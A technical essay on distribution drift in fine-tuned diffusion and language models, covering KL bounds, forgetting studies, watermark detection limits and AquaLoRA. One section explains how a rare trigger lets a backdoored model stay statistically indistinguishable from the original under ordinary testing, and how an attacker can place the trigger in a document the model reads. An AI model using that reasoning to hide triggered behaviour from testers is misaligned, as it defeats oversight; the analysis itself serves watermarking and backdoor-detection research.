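Developers rarely minimise the sum in the bound. In AquaLoRA, a typical example, Feng and colleagues pick the step t uniformly at random and weight every step equally. The weights in the bound vary a lot. In the schedule used by Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 1 − α_t rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. If σ_t² equals 1 − α_t, then w_t is 0.27 at t = 2, 0.010 at t = 100 and 0.0055 at t = 500. Equal weighting therefore gives the last, least noisy steps of generation less weight than the bound does.

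A small unweighted loss still limits drift, but less tightly. The weights from t = 2 onwards add up to about 9.4, so if the squared error is the same at every step, the KL divergence is at most about 9.4 times that error. If the developer knows only the average error, all of the error might occur at t = 2, and the limit rises to about 270 times the average.

Even a factor of 9.4 is demanding, because the squared error adds up over all 16,384 numbers in a standard Stable Diffusion latent. On this schedule, guaranteeing at most 0.2 nats would require a typical error of about 0.001 per number, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise. The theorem gives good reason to expect matching to reduce drift, but it's unlikely to give a useful figure for a real image model.

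Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) tested loss weights from a continuous-time version of the bound in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*. These weights consistently raised the probability the models gave to real images, but made FID slightly worse. A developer who wants good-looking images may therefore have reason to keep the usual weights.

#### Noised samples instead of denoising paths

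Developers also tend to add noise to finished images, as Feng and colleagues do, rather than record denoising paths. The resulting noisy images have the right distribution only if the original model's sampler exactly reverses the noising process for its own images.

Song and colleagues prove a bound that uses noised images directly and holds for images from any source. For images from the original model, drift is at most the weighted squared difference between the new model's predictions and the ideal predictions for those images, plus a small term for any trace of the image that survives at the highest noise level.

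Replay trains towards those ideal predictions, so this bound applies to it directly. For prediction matching, the bound becomes twice the weighted matching loss plus twice the original model's error, because the square of a sum can be as much as twice the sum of the squares. Fan and colleagues leave out this doubling when they derive their matching loss, because they apply the triangle inequality to squared distances, where it can fail. For example, two gaps of 1 in the same direction make a gap of 2, whose square is 4, while the squares of the two gaps add up to only 2. Leaving out the doubling is harmless if the original model's predictions are already ideal for its samples.

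With guided samples, the original model's error can be large, as in the one-dimensional example in the previous section. This makes the limit on drift from this proof loose, but it doesn't mean that matching causes drift.

#### Guidance

During guided generation, the sum in the bound uses guided predictions, while training usually compares unguided ones. If only the prompted prediction changes, a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies that change's contribution to the bound by about 56, because the bound squares the differences. If the prompted and unprompted predictions change by equal amounts in opposite directions, the factor is 196.

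AquaLoRA's images seem much less sensitive to guidance scale than the bound is. Feng and colleagues found that DreamSim distance rose 7%, from 0.195 to 0.209, when the guidance scale doubled from 5 to 10. If only the prompted prediction had changed, its term in the bound would have quadrupled. The changes in the prompted and unprompted predictions may partly cancel, but DreamSim is not a KL divergence and can miss differences that a watermark detector would find.

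#### Deterministic samplers

The derivation divides by σ_t², so it fails for the many popular samplers that add no noise after the start. If two models step without noise from the same point to different points, the KL divergence between those steps is infinite, however close the points are. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022) notes the same problem when comparing a deterministic step with a noisy one.

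Song and colleagues' bound also covers only the noisy sampler. They show that the deterministic sampler has the same output distribution as the noisy one if the network's predictions are exactly right for some noised distribution, but a fine-tuned network may not meet that condition.

A different argument bounds the gap between the images that the original and fine-tuned models produce from the same noise. Suppose each of 30 steps stretches the existing gap by at most 10% and adds a new gap of at most d. The final gap is then at most about 165 · d. This limits visible change but not TV. For example, setting the last bit of every pixel value to 0 barely changes a picture, but a program that checks those bits can easily recognise the altered version.

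Feng and colleagues found DreamSim scores of 0.200 or 0.201 with each of six samplers. All six are normally deterministic, so these scores don't show what would happen with a sampler that adds noise.

#### A finite set of prompts

The bound holds separately for each prompt, but training can compare the models on only some prompts. Feng and colleagues used 10,000 image captions and 10,000 prompts from a public collection. A low average loss on these 20,000 prompts does not guarantee a low loss on any other prompt.

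Random testing can put an upper bound on how common large changes are. Suppose an owner tests 20,000 new prompts, drawn at random from normal use, and finds no large change. With 95% confidence, such changes affect fewer than about 1 in 6,700 prompts in normal use. The test can still easily miss a prompt that someone has chosen to be rare. The test prompts must also not have been used in training, since training directly reduces the loss on the prompts it uses.

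### A large loss does not prove drift

The path bound can also greatly overestimate drift. For example, if an error makes the sampler move each point in a round cloud slightly clockwise around the centre, every path changes but the cloud keeps its shape. The error raises the matching loss without causing drift.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, make this precise for continuous-time samplers. They split the prediction error into a gradient part, which can move probability between regions, and a remainder that circulates without changing the density. They prove a tighter bound that uses only the gradient part, and show that no increasing function of the full squared error can give a general lower bound on the difference between two distributions.

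In one illustration, two sets of errors have nearly the same total size, but one leaves the generated distribution unchanged while the other makes it miss some of its clusters.

The distinction between the gradient part of the error and the full error also matters in trained networks. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, Khelifa and colleagues compared both with an FID-style measure of quality. The rank correlation for the gradient part was 0.97 in both their smallest and largest networks, while for the full error it was 0.76 in the smallest and 0.94 in the largest. These experiments compare models with their training data, but the mathematical argument also applies to an original model and its fine-tuned copy. An owner can therefore take a low matching loss as some evidence of low drift, but has to examine the outputs before concluding that a high loss means high drift.

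### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Forgetting is the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the forward KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks. This finding goes beyond the theorem, which covers only the prompts on which the developer measures the divergence.

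Their clearest evidence comes from a small network that first learned to recognise both clothing and handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4, so many output distributions could solve the task perfectly. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

A curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, and total variation explained 80%. Measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34% to 58%, even when they counted changes to sensitive parameters more heavily, as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does. This is some reason to penalize changes in outputs rather than changes in weights.

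Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would keep the KL divergence lowest. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they changed the divergence deliberately and forgetting changed with it.

The relationship was weaker in language models. In a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics, science questions and tool use, forward KL explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates. They have no explanation for why a larger divergence on one task should damage performance on others, and they did not test the largest models.

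Later results are mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation when models learned from one dataset, but often a negative one for instruction-following when they learned from another. Each of those correlations is based on only six runs, so the negative ones are weak evidence against the relationship. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relationship in its theory, so it adds no independent support.

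Luo and colleagues challenge this idea more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train models that handle images and text on a series of recent reasoning tasks. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts did not reduce forgetting of earlier tasks, and it made the new tasks harder to learn. They argue that the penalty protects earlier tasks only if the old and new prompts are similar. For small updates, *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise bounds forgetting by the divergence on prompts from earlier tasks.

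It seems reasonable to treat KL on the training prompts as a warning sign and to rely on low KL on the prompts of interest for protection. An owner adding a watermark is in a better position than Luo and colleagues assume, because the owner still has the original model and can run it on any prompt they want to protect. The experiments also involve ordinary fine-tuning, and don't test an attempt to keep divergence low on test prompts while changing the model a lot elsewhere, which is what someone planting a backdoor would want.

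### Forgetting on unrelated prompts in image models

When Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth's preservation loss, they looked for damage within the subject's own class. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) checked a much wider range of images. They fine-tuned a separate copy of an image model on each of ten concepts, including a lamp, a cat and a lighthouse, using five pictures per concept. They then generated images from 10,000 user-written prompts, most of them unrelated to the new concepts. Even with DreamBooth's preservation loss, many images differed considerably from the original model's image for the same prompt and starting noise, and some no longer matched the prompt.

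To measure the damage more systematically, Laria and colleagues used the models as image classifiers. This method adds noise to a photograph and picks the class name that lets the model predict the noise most accurately. They compared ordinary DreamBooth with a version that replaced replay with prediction matching on similar class images. The table shows average accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the largest loss for any one class in percentage points.

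| Test images | Original model | DreamBooth with replay | DreamBooth with prediction matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 81.60 | 75.92 (32.40) | 80.60 (14.00) |
| Pets | 86.87 | 82.61 (36.43) | 86.37 (16.43) |
| Food | 71.09 | 65.48 (56.00) | 68.79 (44.00) |
| Aircraft | 23.40 | 19.36 (58.00) | 21.54 (44.00) |

Matching recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR10 and pets, and more than half on food and aircraft, without reducing likeness to the new subject. This is better evidence for matching over replay than the ablations in the previous section, because only the target of the preservation loss changed. It also shows that matching on one class can protect unrelated classes, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

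Laria and colleagues also compared sets of images generated from common prompts. As a control, they measured the distance between two sets that the original model had generated from different random seeds. The DreamBooth models' images were further from the original's than those two sets were from each other, which shows that the distributions had changed by more than sampling noise. Matching the original model reduced the gap considerably, though some shift in colour remained.

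With matching, one CIFAR10 class still lost 14 points, while the average fell by just one. Losses for individual classes are harder to interpret because some classes will do worse by chance, and picking the worst of many exaggerates the damage. That exaggeration should be limited here because CIFAR10 has only ten classes.

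## How much change a watermark or a trigger requires

An always-on watermark works only if fine-tuning changes the model's output distribution. If the fine-tuned model produced every image with its original probability, a detector would accept images from the original and fine-tuned models equally often. A detector's error rates therefore set a lower bound on how far the distribution has moved.

### Detection power as a lower bound on drift

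Let A be the set of outputs that a detector accepts, P_0 the output distribution of the original model and P_θ that of the fine-tuned model. The true positive rate is then P_θ(A). If the owner counts false alarms on the original model's outputs, the false positive rate is P_0(A). TV is the largest difference in probability over all sets of outputs, so

TV(P_θ, P_0) ≥ P_θ(A) − P_0(A) = TPR − FPR

The data-processing inequality from the previous section gives a similar bound for KL divergence. The detector turns each output into a yes or a no, and this can't increase the divergence between the two models. Therefore

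KL(P_θ ‖ P_0) ≥ d(TPR ‖ FPR), with d(a ‖ b) = a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here d(a ‖ b) is the binary divergence, meaning the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b.

Both bounds hold for any watermark and any detector. If the owner measures the two rates over a mix of prompts, the bounds apply to the average drift over that mix. However, a detector with a low TPR doesn't show that drift is low, since another detector might do better.

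Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, likewise treat watermark detection as a statistical test whose difficulty depends on TV. They point out that a penalty for departing from the original model directly opposes the reward for a strong watermark, so they anchor their language models to human text or to a stronger model from the same family. Anchoring to the original model gave no improvement over the simpler watermark they started from, at equal text quality. Their method aims to produce good text rather than to preserve the original distribution.

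### A 48-bit example

Stable Signature's detector requires 41 of 48 bits to match. The usual calculation of the false positive rate, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Gaussian Shading++*, assumes that each bit read from an unmarked image is an independent toss of a fair coin. The probability of at least m matches is then

FPR = (1/2⁴⁸) · Σ_{i=m}^{48} C(48, i)

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match. For m = 41, this is about 0.31 in a million. For m = 40, it is 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate below one in a million.

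If the detector also finds 99% of marked images, TV is at least about 0.99. With an FPR of exactly one in a million, the KL divergence is at least

0.99 · log(0.99/0.000001) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.999999) ≈ 13.6 nats

With the actual FPR of 0.31 in a million, the minimum is 14.8 nats.

These minimums hold no matter how similar the images look. DreamSim barely distinguishes Stable Signature's marked images from unmarked ones, but a detector this accurate could identify which model produced an image about 99.5% of the time, if both models were equally likely to have produced it.

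The fair-coin assumption matters much more for KL than for TV. If 1% of the original model's images already matched 41 bits, the minimum TV would fall only to 0.98, but the minimum KL would fall to 4.5 nats. The assumption can fail, as it did for the raw extractor in Stable Signature. An owner relying on testing alone would need about three million images from the original model, with no false alarms, to confirm an FPR of one in a million with 95% confidence.

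Tracing leaks requires a larger shift. Suppose the owner gives each of 1,000 customers a copy of the model with its own 48-bit string, and checks every suspect image against all 1,000 strings. To keep the total FPR below one in a million, each check needs an FPR of about one in a billion, which requires 44 matching bits. With that per-check FPR, a TPR of 0.99 requires each copy to be at least 20.5 nats from the original.

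#### What this means for the matching loss

The minimum of 13.6 nats is for reverse KL. Forward KL must be at least d(FPR ‖ TPR), or about 4.6 nats for the same detector. If the mark is in the denoising network, the path bound in the previous section limits forward KL to at most the weighted matching loss, so that loss must also be at least about 4.6 nats.

The required change to a single prediction can be tiny. With the noise schedule from the previous section and equal squared errors at every step, 4.6 nats corresponds to a typical error of about 0.005 per number in the latent, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A very small matching loss therefore doesn't rule out a nearly perfect detector. AquaLoRA's watermark offset allows the required shift.

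### The cost of favouring some tokens

A text watermark can spread its drift over many tokens. In a common design, the key selects a set of tokens at each step, often half the vocabulary, and the decoding program makes those tokens more likely. The detector counts how many tokens in a text belong to the set selected at their step.

Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, calculate the smallest change that can achieve this. Suppose the original model gives the set a total probability of M, and the watermark needs the set to have a probability of at least τ. If M is below τ, the smallest possible KL divergence of the new next-token distribution from the original one is

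τ · log(τ/M) + (1 − τ) · log((1 − τ)/(1 − M))

If M is already at least τ, the minimum is zero. Deng and colleagues call the average of this minimum over contexts the watermarkability cost. The minimum is again the binary divergence, with "the token is in the set" as the detector's test. A watermark reaches it by multiplying the probabilities of tokens in the set by one factor and those of all other tokens by another. Adding the same number to the score of every token in the set, before the model converts scores to probabilities, has this effect.

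Raising a set's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.020 nats per token, or about 4 nats over 200 tokens. The three-token example from the background section made the same change with a slightly higher divergence, 0.0207 nats, because it did not scale the other two tokens' probabilities by the same factor. Scaling them to 0.24 and 0.16 would have reached the minimum of 0.0201.

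In 200 tokens, unmarked text would contain about 100 tokens from the chosen sets, and marked text about 120. A threshold of 117 gives an FPR of about 1% and a TPR of about 69%. Matching the image detector's error rates requires 13.6 nats, and therefore at least 680 tokens. A detector that only counts tokens would need roughly 1,200, because 680 is a lower bound that a particular detector may not reach.

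Watermarks that put almost every token in their chosen set require much more change. Deng and colleagues measured the change at τ = 0.99 for six watermarking rules on two language models. It ranged from 0.94 to 1.96 nats per token for OPT-125M, a small older model, and from 2.34 to 4.60 for Qwen3-8B, a larger and newer one. The figures are probably higher for Qwen3-8B because stronger models often put nearly all their probability on one next token. The required change is 0.64 nats if M is always 0.5, but it averages 2.25 nats if M is 0.01 half the time and 0.99 the other half. The second figure is close to those for Qwen3-8B with sets that cover half the vocabulary.

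Across the 12 combinations of model and rule, the change a rule required had a correlation of 0.93 with the rise in log-perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely the original model finds a text. But under one rule, marked text from OPT-125M had 9% lower perplexity than unmarked text, even though the rule required a change of 1.14 nats per token. Perplexity can fall when text becomes more predictable, so an owner can't take an unchanged or improved score as evidence of low drift.

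Deng and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter to raise the probability of the requested sets, which they describe as a way to reduce the distortion. Compared with adding a large number to the scores, the adapter lowered perplexity by an average of 46% on OPT and 5% on Qwen. In a given context, however, the formula already gives the smallest possible distance between the marked distribution and the original, so no adapter can reduce it further.

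### Watermarks that preserve the distribution on average

Distortion-free text watermarks, which preserve the distribution on average over random keys, seem to contradict the lower bound. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, use a token-picking rule from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that has this property. For each candidate token i, the key supplies a random number ξ_i between 0 and 1. If p_i is the token's probability, the program picks the token with the smallest value of

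−log(ξ_i) / p_i

The program picks the token with the smallest −log(ξ_i)/p_i. This is equivalent to the Gumbel-max rule, which adds Gumbel noise to each log-probability and picks the largest total. Each −log(ξ_i)/p_i is an exponential random variable with rate p_i. Among independent exponential variables, each is the smallest with probability proportional to its rate. The rates add up to 1, so the program picks token i with probability exactly p_i.

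For example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and random numbers of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, the three values are 1.02, 0.35 and 8.05. The program picks the second token. With fresh random numbers, it would pick that token 30% of the time.

The detector looks up the random number ξ for each token in a text. The rule favours tokens with ξ near 1, so −log(ξ) tends to be low in marked text. Its average in unmarked text is 1, and Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that its expected value for a marked token equals the probability the model gave that token. A token the model was certain to produce therefore gives the detector no evidence, while a token with a probability of 0.1 has an expected value of 0.1, which is 0.9 below the unmarked average.

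Predictable text is hard to watermark. The average reduction per token was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, but only 0.28 for the instruction-following model Alpaca-7B. At a false positive rate of 1%, only about a quarter of Alpaca's responses were detectable, even though their median length was around 100 tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues also show that no choice of key can overcome this problem while leaving the distribution unchanged on average.

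To see why such a watermark doesn't violate the lower bound, let P_k be the output distribution under key k. The average of P_k over all keys is P_0, but the detector uses a different acceptance set A_k for each key. Its detection rate under one key is P_k(A_k) and its false alarm rate is P_0(A_k), so

TV(P_k, P_0) ≥ P_k(A_k) − P_0(A_k)

A detector can work well only if the distributions under individual keys are far from the original. These differences from the original cancel out when someone mixes outputs from many keys without knowing which key produced each one.

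The cancellation fails when the program reuses random numbers. Kuditipudi and colleagues use a long list of n random numbers (or sets of numbers) as the key and start each response at a random place in it. For T responses of up to m tokens each, the drift of the whole collection is at most the probability that some responses use overlapping parts of the list, which is at most about mT²/n. For 1,000 responses of 200 tokens, keeping this bound below 1% requires a list of about 20 billion entries. The detector has to search the whole list, so a longer list slows detection.

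### Watermarks that hide from observers without the key

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) use cryptography to give a different guarantee. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the marked model from the original, even if it can send both models many prompts of its choice. The guarantee relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and does not cover observers with unlimited computing power.

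Their scheme writes each token as a string of bits. In the simplest version, which marks one response, the key is a list of secret random numbers u_j between 0 and 1. The model gives bit j a probability p_j of being 1, and the program outputs 1 if u_j ≤ p_j and 0 otherwise. The detector scores each bit as log(1/u_j) if it is 1 and log(1/(1 − u_j)) if it is 0. The expected score is 1 for unmarked text and 1 plus the bit's entropy in nats for marked text. For 200 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected totals are 200 and 339, nearly ten standard deviations apart.

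To mark many responses with the same key, the program first samples bits in the ordinary way until this opening contains enough randomness to be practically unique. It then computes each later u_j by applying a pseudorandom function to the key, the opening and the position in the text. The function's outputs look random to anyone without the key. The detector tries each possible opening. Predictable responses remain unmarked because any detectable change to them would reveal the watermark.

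The key is fixed here, so the lower bound applies directly to the marked model. For responses with enough randomness, the marked model's total variation distance from the original is close to 1, because a detector with the key can reliably tell their outputs apart. If the owner publishes the key, anyone can run that detector. Christ, Gunn and Zamir argue that text quality would still be unaffected, as long as the definition of quality doesn't depend on the key.

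Similar methods exist for images. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* uses a pseudorandom error-correcting code to choose the starting noise of a diffusion model. An earlier method, Gaussian Shading, needed a new key for each image. Yang and colleagues instead use a fixed key and hide a fresh random seed in each image's starting noise, where the detector can recover it. Their guarantee is again computational. These methods leave the weights unmarked.

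### Why one key in the weights loses these guarantees

When an owner fine-tunes a single key into a model and releases it, every user receives the distribution P_k for that key, so its drift from P_0 no longer averages out across keys. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a corresponding result for repeated generation in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, showing that a watermark must have zero strength if it preserves the joint distribution of any number of texts even when keys repeat.

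The Gumbel-max rule changes the distribution a lot under a fixed key. With the random numbers in the example above, it always picks the second token, whose original probability was 0.3, so the TV is 0.7 and the KL divergence from the original is 1.2 nats. Averaged over keys, the KL divergence at each step equals the entropy of the original distribution, 1.03 nats here. The token-set watermark that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 is not distortion-free, but its KL divergence is just 0.02 nats per token under any key whose token set has an original probability of 0.5.

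Aaronson's watermark repeats its choice whenever the preceding tokens repeat. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this by asking Alpaca-7B for lists, with the watermark using only one preceding token as context. Because the same comma or line break preceded every item, the watermark kept selecting the same next token, and the lists became repetitive.

Other rules keep some randomness. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe one that uses the key to shuffle the tokens, removes the first half of the total probability and doubles the rest. Under a fixed key, this limits TV to 0.5 and KL to log 2, or 0.69 nats, per token. Their own method further reduces the drift from reused keys, but its watermark is weaker.

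Releasing the weights also undermines the computational guarantee, which applies only to observers who see just the text. Someone with the weights can read the probability of every possible next token. If fine-tuning taught a model to imitate the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir exactly, the next bit would be certain once the random opening ended. A user could notice this without knowing the key.

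In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) put a fixed key in the weights and accept the resulting drift. The key is a set of random Gaussian numbers, one added to each token's bias, which is a constant that the last layer adds to the token's score. The detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in a text, and about 300 tokens are enough for detection. If the key raises a token's score by 0.1, the token's odds rise by about 10% in every context. Anyone with the original weights can recover the key by subtracting the original biases from the new ones. The proof that the watermark is hard to remove assumes that the attacker is uncertain about the original weights.

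### Why a trigger can leave the average almost unchanged

A trigger lets an owner or attacker confine a change to prompts that ordinary users almost never write. Let p be the probability that a prompt from normal use contains the trigger. Let T be the average TV between the two models on prompts with the trigger, and r the average TV on all other prompts. Both models receive the same prompts, so the overall TV is

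TV = p · T + (1 − p) · r

If the behaviour changes only when the trigger is present, r is zero. Since T cannot exceed 1, the overall TV is at most p. T can still be 1, in which case the new model never answers a triggered prompt with a reply that the original might have given.

With p equal to one in a billion, the probability that a million random prompts include the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

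If r is zero, this also limits every test based on those prompts and their replies. TPR minus FPR cannot exceed about 0.001, however the tester analyses the replies. The tester would need about 693 million prompts for a 50% chance of encountering the trigger.

The owner of a fingerprint knows the trigger and can send it directly, so one query may give a TPR of 0.99 at an FPR of one in a million. The lower bound still applies, but only to the triggered prompt, where TV must be at least about 0.99. An always-on watermark must produce its signal on ordinary prompts, so the required drift appears in the average over normal use.

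A backdoor can add very little to the average KL divergence between the new model and the original. If the new model gives a fixed reply to the trigger with near certainty, and the original would have given it once in a trillion times, reverse KL on that prompt is about 28 nats. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, this adds 0.000000028 nats to the average.

Fine-tuning usually changes the model's outputs on ordinary prompts a little too, so r is above zero. If an owner measures an average TV of 0.02, almost all of it is r. A trigger with p of one in a billion could change that figure only in the ninth decimal place, far below the sampling error of any realistic test. Preservation training can lower r and make the model better for ordinary users, but a lower average TV is not evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

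The bound also depends on who chooses the prompts. A common word makes a poor trigger, because even a phrase that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 would appear in about 100 of every million prompts. But an attacker who knows a rare trigger can use it at will, or place it in a document or code file that the model reads. For inputs the attacker controls, p may be 1, whatever its value in normal use.

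A tester can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear, but searching may not be enough either. Christ, Gunn and Zamir note that researchers have used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks.

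## Watermarks present in every image

AquaLoRA (Feng et al.) adapts prediction matching to watermarks. A model that matched the original exactly would carry no watermark, so AquaLoRA trains the model to match a copy of the original distribution in which every latent is shifted by the same small offset, which encodes the message.

### From a secret message to a change in the weights

Feng and colleagues begin by training two small networks. The secret encoder turns a 48-bit message into an offset Δ, an array of numbers with the same shape as Stable Diffusion's latent. The secret decoder reads the message back from a finished image. During training, the program turns a photograph into a latent, adds Δ, decodes the result into an image and distorts it with JPEG compression, cropping, blur, noise or colour changes. One loss penalises wrong bits. Two others penalise visible differences, and one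 of these covers only the small region that changed most, because earlier versions produced strong local blotches.

Feng and colleagues made the offset depend on the message but not on the picture because earlier work had found that diffusion models learn a watermark more easily when it is the same in every training image. They add the offset to the latent because encoding an image as a latent tends to destroy marks made in its pixels.

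The next stage trains a LoRA in the U-Net to produce the offset during generation. An ordinary LoRA adds a correction BA to each weight matrix. AquaLoRA puts a diagonal matrix between the two factors:

ΔW = B · S(m) · A, with S(m) = diag(1 + (1/√48) · Σ_i m_i · v_i)

Here m_i is the i-th bit of the message, 0 or 1, and v_i is a vector with one number for each rank. A LoRA of rank 320, the default, is a sum of 320 simple corrections, and S(m) sets the strength of each one. If all the bits are 0, every strength is 1. Training uses random messages, so the owner can later put a new message into a copy of the model by computing a new S(m), without retraining. The owner then multiplies ΔW by a constant, 1.05 in the main experiments, and adds the result to the weights. A larger constant makes the message easier to read but changes the images more.

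The training images come from the model itself. Feng and colleagues generated them from 10,000 image captions and 10,000 user-written prompts, at a guidance scale of 7.5. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Take an image with its prompt c and encode it as a latent z_0.
2. Draw a random message m, compute its offset Δ and set S(m) in the LoRA.
3. Draw a step t and Gaussian noise ε.
4. Compute the ordinary noisy latent z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε and the shifted one z′_t = √ᾱ_t · (z_0 + Δ) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.
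5. Update the LoRA to reduce ‖ε_θ(z′_t, t, c) − ε_0(z_t, t, c)‖², where ε_0 is the frozen original's prediction and ε_θ is the new model's.

Feng and colleagues call this prior-preserving fine-tuning. It differs from plain prediction matching only in that the two models receive different inputs.

### Matching a shifted copy of the original

The loss follows from a change of variables. The two noisy latents differ by a known amount:

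z′_t = z_t + √ᾱ_t · Δ

The ideal noise prediction is the average of all the noise that could have produced a given noisy latent. Since Δ is fixed, each z′_t corresponds to exactly one z_t, and the same noise produces both. The averages are therefore equal:

ε*_shifted(z_t + √ᾱ_t · Δ) = ε*_original(z_t)

Replacing the ideal original predictor with the frozen model's gives the loss in step 5.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional model's outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we shift them by 0.2. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, the original model predicts noise of 0.71 for an input of 1. The shifted model should predict the same noise for an input of 1.14, where the original would predict 0.81. Removing the predicted noise gives a clean value of 0.71 for the original model at input 1 and 0.91 for the shifted model at input 1.14, a difference of exactly 0.2.

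Feng and colleagues reach the same loss by a longer route, through the variational bound that Ho, Jain and Abbeel used to train diffusion models. Their appendix contains a slip. It gives the reverse step of the shifted distribution the same mean as that of the original, μ_0(z_t), although the latent at step t − 1 has also moved. The correct mean is

μ_0(z_t) + √ᾱ_{t−1} · Δ

The new model's mean contains z′_t/√α_t, which equals z_t/√α_t + √ᾱ_{t−1} · Δ. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the shift and leaves only the difference between the noise predictions. So the final loss is correct, although the equations as printed would leave an extra term in it.

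At zero loss, the new model would be a translated copy of the original, so the path bound for this loss limits drift from that copy, not from the original. Even a slight translation can change the distribution a lot. If the 16,384 numbers in a latent were independent with a standard deviation of 1, moving each by 0.04 would give a KL divergence of about 13 nats. This is close to the minimum needed to detect 99% of marked images at a false positive rate of one in a million.

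### Fidelity and visible change

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the secret decoder recovered 95.79% of the bits, or about 46 of 48. It detected 99.0% of marked images at a nominal false positive rate of one in a million, and 90.6% on average after distortions. FID against 5,000 photographs rose from 24.26 to 24.88. The average DreamSim distance between marked and unmarked images from the same starting noise was 0.201. These pairs usually had similar layouts but differed in details.

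FID can stay almost the same while every image changes, because it compares only the means and covariances of whole collections. Suppose three images have values of 1, 2 and 3 on some feature, and after fine-tuning the same prompts give images with values of 2, 3 and 1. The mean and spread are the same even though every image has changed. Similarly, changing the random seed of an unmarked model changes every image in a large collection but leaves the means and covariances almost the same.

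FID differences of a few tenths are also hard to interpret here. Feng and colleagues trained versions with longer messages, using a LoRA of rank 512:

| Message length | FID | DreamSim | Bit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (rank 320) | 24.88 | 0.201 | 95.79 |
| 64 bits | 24.53 | 0.229 | 94.47 |
| 100 bits | 24.72 | 0.238 | 90.11 |

The longer messages changed individual images more, yet both versions had a better FID than the 48-bit one.

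Feng and colleagues attribute the size of the DreamSim score to iterative denoising, which amplifies small differences. The derivation suggests that a perfectly trained model would avoid most of this amplification. With a sampler that adds no noise, its sampling path would stay √ᾱ_t · Δ away from a path of the original model that began from almost the same noise. The final latent should then be close to the original model's final latent plus Δ.

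The watermark's offset alone probably accounts for only a few hundredths of the 0.201 DreamSim score, so most of the score seems to come from imperfect training. In the first training stage, the offset left images with a PSNR of 29.85 decibels. PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, and a higher value means a closer match. When Feng and colleagues swapped in four other image decoders, PSNR was lower, between 24.7 and 27.5, but DreamSim was only 0.013 to 0.033.

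Their results with larger LoRAs support this explanation. Raising the rank from 128 to 512 increased bit accuracy from 92.23% to 96.29% and reduced DreamSim from 0.224 to 0.192. If embedding the message required the visible changes, a LoRA that embedded it more reliably should not have reduced them. Another possible cause is guidance. The published algorithm always trains with a prompt, so it doesn't directly correct errors in the empty-prompt prediction that guided sampling also uses.

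### The ablation against ordinary training

Feng and colleagues also trained the LoRA with the ordinary diffusion loss, whose target is the actual noise instead of the original model's prediction. After the same 30 epochs, bit accuracy was 48.11%, no better than guessing. The images also changed more than they did with prior-preserving fine-tuning, with a DreamSim of 0.330.

They note that the ordinary loss was about a hundred times larger, and infer that most of it went into learning the distribution of the training images. But a large part of that loss is the constant from the section on replay, which doesn't move the model in any particular direction on average. The constant makes individual updates noisier, which may be why the faint signal from the offset got lost. The DreamSim score is much better evidence of unwanted change than the size of the loss.

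### Averaging images and averaging models

Feng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of a fixed offset: anyone with enough marked latents and comparable unmarked ones can estimate Δ by subtracting the unmarked average from the marked average. If each number in a latent has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 10,000 latents of each kind leaves an error of about 0.014 per number, so an offset of 0.04 would stand out. Someone who knew Δ could remove the mark from an image or add it to one the model didn't make.

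Feng and colleagues consider the attack difficult because it needs many unmarked images from the same distribution. That is plausible for a customised model whose unmarked version never left its owner's computer, but much less so for public Stable Diffusion, since anyone can run the unmarked version. They suggest changing the watermark regularly and marking only important content, but neither measure changes the offset in a copy that the owner has already released.

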